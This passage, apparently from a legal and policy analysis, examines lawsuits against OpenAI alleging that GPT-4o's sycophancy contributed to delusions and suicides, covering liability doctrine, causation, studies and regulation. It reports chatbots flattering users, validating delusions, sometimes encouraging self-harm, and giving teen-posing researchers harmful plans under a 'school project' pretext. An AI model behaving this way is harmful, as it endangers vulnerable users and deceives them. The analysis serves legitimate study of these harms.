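- On a set of deliberately difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an automated grader passed 91 per cent of the new model's replies, against 77 per cent for the previous version of GPT-5.
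- Clinicians graded more than 1,800 replies to difficult prompts and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer bad ones from the new model than from GPT-4o.

The clinicians' grades are the most relevant to the lawsuits because they include GPT-4o. Its successor gave 52 per cent fewer bad replies to prompts about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI presented this as progress, but the plaintiffs can present it as evidence that a safer design was possible. They would still have to show that OpenAI could have built it in time.

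All three results warrant caution. OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and published the scores without releasing the underlying data. The clinicians agreed only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so about a quarter of the replies had no settled right answer to measure against. A percentage fall also does not show how many failures remain. A 91 per cent pass rate means about one reply in eleven still failed, although the prompts were chosen for their difficulty.

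OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.07 per cent of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 per cent have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. In February 2026, it reported more than 900 million weekly users. If the 0.15 per cent figure still held then, it would amount to about 1.35 million people a week.

That number shows that OpenAI handles so many of these conversations that even a small rate of bad replies would affect many people. It does not show that ChatGPT made anyone suicidal. About one American adult in twenty reports serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any service with hundreds of millions of users will have many suicidal people among them.

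The estimate is also easily skewed, as OpenAI acknowledged, because the conversations are so rare. A detector that wrongly flagged just one in a thousand ordinary users would produce about 900,000 false alarms among 900 million users, equal to two-thirds of the estimate. It would also miss anyone who hid their intentions. And since OpenAI published the figures after GPT-5 had become the default, they can't show how common such conversations were with GPT-4o in the spring of 2025.

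### Outside tests

Before most of these changes, researchers at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested ChatGPT by posing as 13-year-olds and asking about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. Fortune (2025), which described the study in August 2025, reported that ChatGPT usually began with a warning but gave detailed, personalised plans when the researchers said the information was for a presentation or a school project. With little prompting, it also wrote suicide notes to family and friends. The study shows that the safeguards were easy to get around. It had not been peer reviewed, and the researchers were looking for failures, so it doesn't give a failure rate for ordinary teenagers.

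The same group compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o that October, using 120 prompts on similar subjects. GPT-5 gave harmful answers to 63 and GPT-4o to 52. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its developer interface, which lacks some of ChatGPT's protections, and that the results did not reflect the early October update. Both objections are reasonable, but the result still makes it hard to assume that replacing GPT-4o was in itself an improvement.

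Shortly after parental controls launched, Geoffrey Fowler of *The Washington Post* got around them in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. Age prediction might catch some teenagers who do this, because it doesn't depend on a linked account.

The San Francisco Focal reported that the 15-year-old whose father joined the litigation in 2026 allegedly began telling ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts in late March 2026, and died in April. By then OpenAI had introduced parental controls, routing and age prediction, and had withdrawn GPT-4o. The suit alleges that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services, and that it used Stoic philosophy to romanticise death. OpenAI may dispute this, and one case can't show how well the safeguards work overall. But if the allegations are accurate, the problem continued after GPT-4o was withdrawn.

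### Is ChatGPT a product or a service?

OpenAI's main legal defence is that ChatGPT is a service. In its filings in the coordinated proceeding, it calls ChatGPT "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Strict liability applies only to products, so if OpenAI is right, all seven plaintiffs would lose their two strict liability claims and have to rely mainly on negligence.

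OpenAI's view has good support. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), published by the University of Minnesota's law journals, notes that courts have typically treated software as a service. ChatGPT users send messages to OpenAI's computers and get replies composed for that conversation, from a model that OpenAI keeps changing. This differs from taking home an object that left the factory with a flaw. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California trial judge dismissed a negligent design claim after finding Facebook "more akin to a service than a product".

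The plaintiffs reply that they are suing over design choices, such as persistent memory and the training that made GPT-4o agreeable. They can cite a 2023 federal ruling on social media and teenage addiction, in which the judge looked at each disputed function separately instead of deciding whether a whole platform was a product. If Judge Schulman followed this approach, he could, for example, allow the claim about memory and reject the claim about flattery.

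The closest precedent is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot in federal court in Florida after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed. The company had argued that its chatbot was a service, but Conway treated it as a product for Garcia's claims because they concerned specific design features. She held that product liability could cover defects in the app but not the ideas or expressions within it.

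Of the plaintiffs' five alleged defects, persistent memory and the lack of any automatic end to dangerous chats are matters of software function. Sycophancy and a human-like manner are harder to classify because they exist only in the words ChatGPT writes. OpenAI could argue that objecting to flattery means objecting to expression. The plaintiffs could answer that the defect is in the training, which made flattery likely in millions of conversations, regardless of the exact wording.

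The National Law Review article also points out that no programmer writes a chatbot's individual replies. It quotes Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that developers do not know "at a specific or precise level" why a model makes the choices it does. This could make it difficult for the plaintiffs to identify a flaw in the design, or an alternative that would have avoided it. The argument is weaker for sycophancy than for most model behavior, because OpenAI itself identified a new reward signal as a likely contributor to the April 2025 problem and restored the earlier version within days.

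*Garcia* helps the plaintiffs, but not decisively. It was a federal judge's ruling on whether a Florida case could go ahead, and it does not bind a California court. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the chatbot was defective and no appeal court reviewed Conway's reasoning.

There is no report that Schulman has ruled on the question. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026), published on 1 December, still treated OpenAI's legal responsibility as undecided. Another court might rule first, because in April 2026 a federal judge declined to halt a parallel wrongful death suit against OpenAI, as the Daily Journal reported.

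Schulman's answer will also affect what a jury hears about the safeguards. California does not let plaintiffs use a defendant's later improvements to prove negligence, since companies might otherwise delay them. But in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule does not apply to strict liability. If ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs could try to use parental controls, routing and the retrained model as evidence that OpenAI had safer options for GPT-4o.

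## The dispute over cause, foresight and reasonable care

Even if Judge Schulman rules that ChatGPT is a product, the plaintiffs will have to prove that GPT-4o caused their harm. For the negligence and failure-to-warn claims, they must also show that OpenAI knew or should have known of the danger. The two sides will also argue over whether a safer design for GPT-4o was practical in 2025.

### What California counts as a cause

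California's test for causation is whether the defendant's conduct or product was a "substantial factor" in the harm. The state's standard jury instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm and that is more than remote or trivial. It does not have to be the only cause, but it is not substantial if the same harm would have happened without it.

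Earlier illness does not by itself defeat a claim. Shamblin's suicidal thoughts in high school help OpenAI only if a jury concludes from them that he would have died even if he had never used ChatGPT.

The plaintiffs in the suicide cases also face *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), in which a California appeal court held that someone whose carelessness leads to a suicide is liable only if it caused a mental illness that produced an uncontrollable impulse. If the person who died could still understand and control the act, the law treats the suicide as an independent cause. This is probably why the Shamblins argue that ChatGPT overwhelmed their son's free will. The rule also complicates one of their best exchanges, in which he mentioned missing his brother's graduation. They say the remark shows that he was still undecided, but OpenAI could answer that an undecided person still has a choice. The rule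 comes from negligence law, so its effect on strict liability is less certain.

In the delusion cases, jurors can't tell from common experience whether a chatbot can make someone psychotic, so the plaintiffs will need medical experts to testify that it probably did. Those experts will have to rely on very recent research.

### What the studies show about cause

The analysis that bears most directly on any of the seven plaintiffs is by Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, who studied Brooks's entire conversation of more than a million words. Futurism reported that he used classifiers (programs that label messages) that OpenAI had developed for research with MIT and made public. They marked more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 per cent as affirming Brooks's uniqueness. This is good evidence of what Brooks read over three weeks, but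 it doesn't establish that the agreement made him ill, because a single transcript can't show how readily GPT-4o agreed with people who stayed well.

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. About 81 per cent of the chats were with GPT-4o. A language model labelled every message, and its labels matched the researchers' in 78 per cent of a sample. The chatbots were sycophantic in more than 70 per cent of their messages, and in 37.5 per cent they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Users expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4 per cent of these cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent.

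Brooks's experience was clearly not unique. But the researchers recruited people who already believed a chatbot had harmed them, many through a support group, and left out logs without signs of delusion, so their study cannot show how often heavy use ends this way. It also cannot settle which came first. Conversations lasted more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, but the researchers accept that such messages could be a result of heavy use as well as a cause.

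OpenAI and MIT ran a randomised trial on GPT-4o, a design that can separate cause from effect. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. People who used it for longer each day were lonelier, more emotionally dependent on the chatbot and less sociable at the end, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels.

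The plaintiffs should be careful with this result. The researchers randomised the voice and topic but let participants decide how long to talk, so people who were becoming lonelier may simply have talked more. The companion paper *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the two pre-registered questions, which were also about voice and topic. The trial had no group without a chatbot, and its four main outcomes did not include delusions. Brooks averaged more than 14 hours a day, about 30 times as much as the trial's heaviest user, who averaged under 28 minutes.

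The best evidence that sycophancy itself changes people comes from experiments on advice. The main example is a Stanford study that the plaintiffs quote. Myra Cheng and colleagues posted it in October 2025 with two preregistered experiments on 1,604 people, and *Science* published a version in March 2026. Because the researchers decided which participants got the flattering model, they could attribute people's greater certainty and stubbornness to the flattery. This supports the first step in the plaintiffs' account, that flattery produces false confidence, but it doesn't show that false confidence leads to psychosis or suicide.

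### Why clinicians are cautious

"AI psychosis" is not a clinical diagnosis, as the National Academy of Medicine's *What is AI Psychosis?* notes. The phrase covers both people who develop delusions while using chatbots heavily and people whose existing delusions get worse. The difference matters in court because a defendant who aggravates an existing illness generally owes damages only for the aggravation.

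The clinical evidence is also limited. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a review by Hamilton Morrin, a psychiatrist at King's College London, and colleagues, who collected 17 cases from news articles. Journalists tend to report the most dramatic cases, so this sample can help describe the problem but not measure it. Moore and colleagues cite a separate review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have been harmful. Doctors' notes are a better source than news reports, but showing that a chatbot may have been harmful is not enough to win a lawsuit.

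The illness may also have caused the heavy use. A person entering a manic episode sleeps little, talks a lot and has grand ideas, so a 14-hour conversation about a revolutionary theory could be a symptom. Mental health professionals told the *New York Times* that 5 to 15 per cent of people may be prone to delusional thinking.

Brooks has a fairly good reply. He had no history of mental illness, the false theory developed inside the conversation, and he gave it up after Gemini and other chatbots contradicted it. Doctors investigating a drug's side effects similarly check whether symptoms fade once the patient stops taking the drug. But his recovery also creates a problem for him, because psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. OpenAI could argue that he was never ill. He could then say that ChatGPT deceived him for three weeks,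 which would still explain the damage to his finances and reputation but would fit poorly with the complaint's language of delusional disorder.

None of these studies measures how chatbots affect the risk of suicide, so the families in the death cases will depend on the transcripts, on what relatives and doctors saw, and on experts who can explain how the two relate.

### Foresight and the April rollback

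Brooks's crisis in May and Shamblin's death in July both came after OpenAI withdrew the April 2025 update, so the plaintiffs must show a defect in the version of GPT-4o that the company restored or in a later one. In Tech Justice Law Project's *Amended Complaint*, Brooks's lawyers say the rollback did not prevent his crisis, but they still need to identify the defect.

Reporting by the *New York Times* may help the plaintiffs. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They found that OpenAI replaced a very sycophantic model with an earlier version from late March, known internally as GG. OpenAI's post-mortem described the restored version as having "more balanced responses". But Altman had written on X that "the last couple of" updates were "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the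 reporters say that this included GG. If they are right, OpenAI restored a model that its chief executive had called too sycophantic.

The same investigation contains most of the public evidence on what OpenAI knew.

| When | What OpenAI's staff knew or did |
|---|---|
| 2020–21 | Policy staff worried about users' dependence on Replika, a companion app built on OpenAI's technology. Gretchen Krueger found that the underlying model sometimes gave disturbing replies about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. |
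| March 2025 | Altman and other leaders received emails from users who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. Altman asked staff to investigate. |
| April 2025 | The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone warned that the new update was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. |
| June 2025 | The head of safety systems gave an internal presentation on protecting vulnerable users. |

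The March emails are probably the most useful evidence for Brooks, because they describe something close to what happened to him two months later. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, confirmed that the emails put the behaviour "on our radar". Krueger has said that some harm from training chatbots to keep people coming back "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", but her early tests concerned a different model and product.

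OpenAI can argue that knowing a chatbot flatters people is different from knowing that it could make them psychotic. That distinction is reasonable for early 2025 but becomes weaker with each month. By Shamblin's death in July, the company was already working on protections for vulnerable users. Several details come from unnamed employees, so the plaintiffs will need documents or sworn testimony to prove them.

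The strict liability claim for defective design doesn't require proof that OpenAI foresaw the danger, but evidence that the company knowingly disregarded the danger would help the plaintiffs win punitive damages.

### Was a safer GPT-4o possible?

Under the risk-benefit test, which comes from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), a jury weighs how serious and how likely the danger was against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design. Unusually, once plaintiffs show that the design caused the injury, the defendant must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This favours plaintiffs, who keep the burden of proof in a negligence claim.

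*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of designs. The researchers replayed 589 excerpts from 18 users' conversations to different models and had another model grade the new replies. The rate of delusional behaviour, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, was 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o, 32.3 per cent for OpenAI's older GPT-4 Turbo and 15.6 per cent for GPT-5.4, released in March 2026.

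GPT-4 Turbo is a better comparison for the lawsuits than GPT-5.4, because OpenAI already had GPT-4 Turbo and only built GPT-5.4 a year later. But GPT-4 Turbo discouraged self-harm and violence only 13.2 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for GPT-5.4, so going back to GPT-4 Turbo might have helped Brooks more than Shamblin.

The test also weakens the plaintiffs' comparison with Gemini, because Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 64.1 per cent for delusional behaviour, worse than GPT-4o. 404 Media's *Researchers Simulated a Delusional User to Test Chatbot Safety* describes a separate test in which Gemini was again among the models that encouraged delusions.

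Both sides could question *DelusionEval* at trial. Brooks helped recruit participants for an earlier chat-log study by the same researchers, and OpenAI helped fund the work. The replay also left out persistent memory, one of the alleged defects, so it may understate how GPT-4o behaved in practice.

OpenAI had easier options than building a new model. Adler suggests nudging people to end long chats and start new ones. Safety researchers had a similar idea after the MIT trial, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't act on it for months, partly because some staff thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Their criticism had some merit, but a break reminder takes little effort to add, so it shouldn't have needed strong evidence.

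Restoring an older version in April would have had greater drawbacks. According to the *Times*, OpenAI chose GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding. These are real benefits, and a jury would have to weigh them. The plaintiffs could reply that a person in distress doesn't need those improvements.

Emotional support is also a benefit. A comment on *On ChatGPT psychosis and LLM sycophancy* cites a peer-reviewed study in which 3 per cent of the chatbot users interviewed said, without prompting, that the bot had stopped them from attempting suicide. The data are self-reported and date from late 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even so, OpenAI could fairly argue that a colder or more restrictive chatbot might also lead to deaths.

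### What this means for AI laboratories

In *DelusionEval*, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent when the researchers added 350 earlier messages. A laboratory that tests only short exchanges will miss this increase. Outside researchers can't easily test for it, because Moore and colleagues found it infeasible to remove personal details reliably from longer transcripts and did not release them. The developers hold far more of these transcripts, so they are better placed to run such tests, ideally with memory switched on.

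Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, so OpenAI could have had one well before April 2025. But a test is of little use if a company can ignore the result when usage figures are good. Four employees told the *Times* that people in the A/B test who got the April update were more likely to return daily, which made the update look like a success. A laboratory would do better to set the level of sycophancy that would block a release before it sees those figures. It would also have to repeat the test for every release, since Moore and colleagues found that newer and larger models were not always better.

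**Escalation to a human.** OpenAI had built classifiers that could detect the excessive validation in Brooks's chats, but Adler told Nolan (*An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, 2025) that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". When Brooks wrote to OpenAI, its support staff sent him advice on personalisation settings. OpenAI replied that the exchanges involved an earlier version of ChatGPT.

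*Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) reports that OpenAI's trusted contact feature, which began rolling out in May 2026, uses both software and trained reviewers to decide whether to notify the person a user has chosen. Human review reduces privacy, because a stranger may read some of the most personal things a user has ever written. People who know this may stop confiding in ChatGPT or move to a service without such checks. Making the feature optional lessens the loss of privacy but means that fewer users are covered.

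The law may not require OpenAI to call for help at all. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court held that pastors who had counselled a suicidal man had no legal duty to prevent his death. OpenAI could cite that case to argue that it had no such duty either. The case would be less useful against the allegation that ChatGPT encouraged a suicide, because that allegation concerns harm from the company's own product.

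Before the April launch, OpenAI staff created a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. It would be a mistake for companies to stop putting such concerns in writing, even though a record of overridden warnings can be very damaging in court. Employees can testify about warnings whether or not a record exists, and a company with no record of its reasons will find it hard to show that it took the warnings seriously. A short note of who objected, who decided and why would help show whether a laboratory had been careful.

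### Can candour and later fixes count against a company?

Plaintiffs can use OpenAI's April rollback and its 2 May post-mortem as evidence, depending on the timing of the harm and the type of claim. Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code bars the use of "remedial or precautionary measures" to prove negligence, but only if they were taken after the event. The rollback and post-mortem came before the worst of Brooks's crisis and well before Shamblin's death, so section 1151 gives OpenAI little protection in those cases, and both plaintiffs can use the post-mortem to show that the company knew about sycophancy. Even in a case over earlier harm, a written explanation isn't obviously a "measure", and California generally lets plaintiffs use a party's own statements against it.

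Most of OpenAI's later safeguards came after the harm in most of the seven suits, so section 1151 should keep evidence of them out of the negligence claims. But *Ault v. International Harvester* held that the section does not apply to strict liability claims. In that case, the manufacturer had switched a gearbox from aluminium to iron after an accident. The court reasoned that a mass producer would fix a dangerous product to avoid many more lawsuits, even if the fix could be used as evidence.

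That reasoning holds for fixes, since OpenAI would hardly have left the April update in place to avoid creating evidence. It is weaker for candid explanations, because a company can fix a model without saying what went wrong. If the plaintiffs rely heavily on the post-mortem, the next AI company in this position may publish something closer to OpenAI's vague first statement. Congress addressed a similar problem in aviation by keeping the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of civil damages suits. AI companies have no such protection, and it would be hard to justify for reports they write about themselves.

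### How far regulators have adopted the theory

California's SB 243, in force since 1 January 2026, addresses some of the same issues. It applies to "companion chatbots", defined as systems that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. Operators must have a published protocol for preventing content that encourages suicide or self-harm, and must refer users at risk to crisis services. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

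SB 243 does not ban sycophancy or require tests for it. An earlier draft would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage excessive use, but legislators removed that provision. OpenAI might also argue that ChatGPT is a general assistant and not a companion. In any case, the law came too late to govern the events in the seven suits.

In December 2025, 42 state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, accuses OpenAI of deceptive trade practices and of creating a public nuisance. Like the seven plaintiffs, the state alleges that persistent memory drew users into ever deeper engagement by simulating a personal connection. The state also sues Altman personally, alleging that he chose which features went into production.

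The eight states that sued on 14 October mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded safety claims, especially to parents. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the states cite sycophancy and the imitation of human emotion as evidence that the company manipulated users to increase engagement and build dependency.

These suits largely avoid the private plaintiffs' hardest problem, which is proving that GPT-4o caused a particular person's illness or death. A state that alleges deception has to show instead that OpenAI misled the public about safety. But the states' case depends more on what OpenAI told consumers than on how it trained the model, so a state could win without any court deciding whether sycophancy is a design defect.
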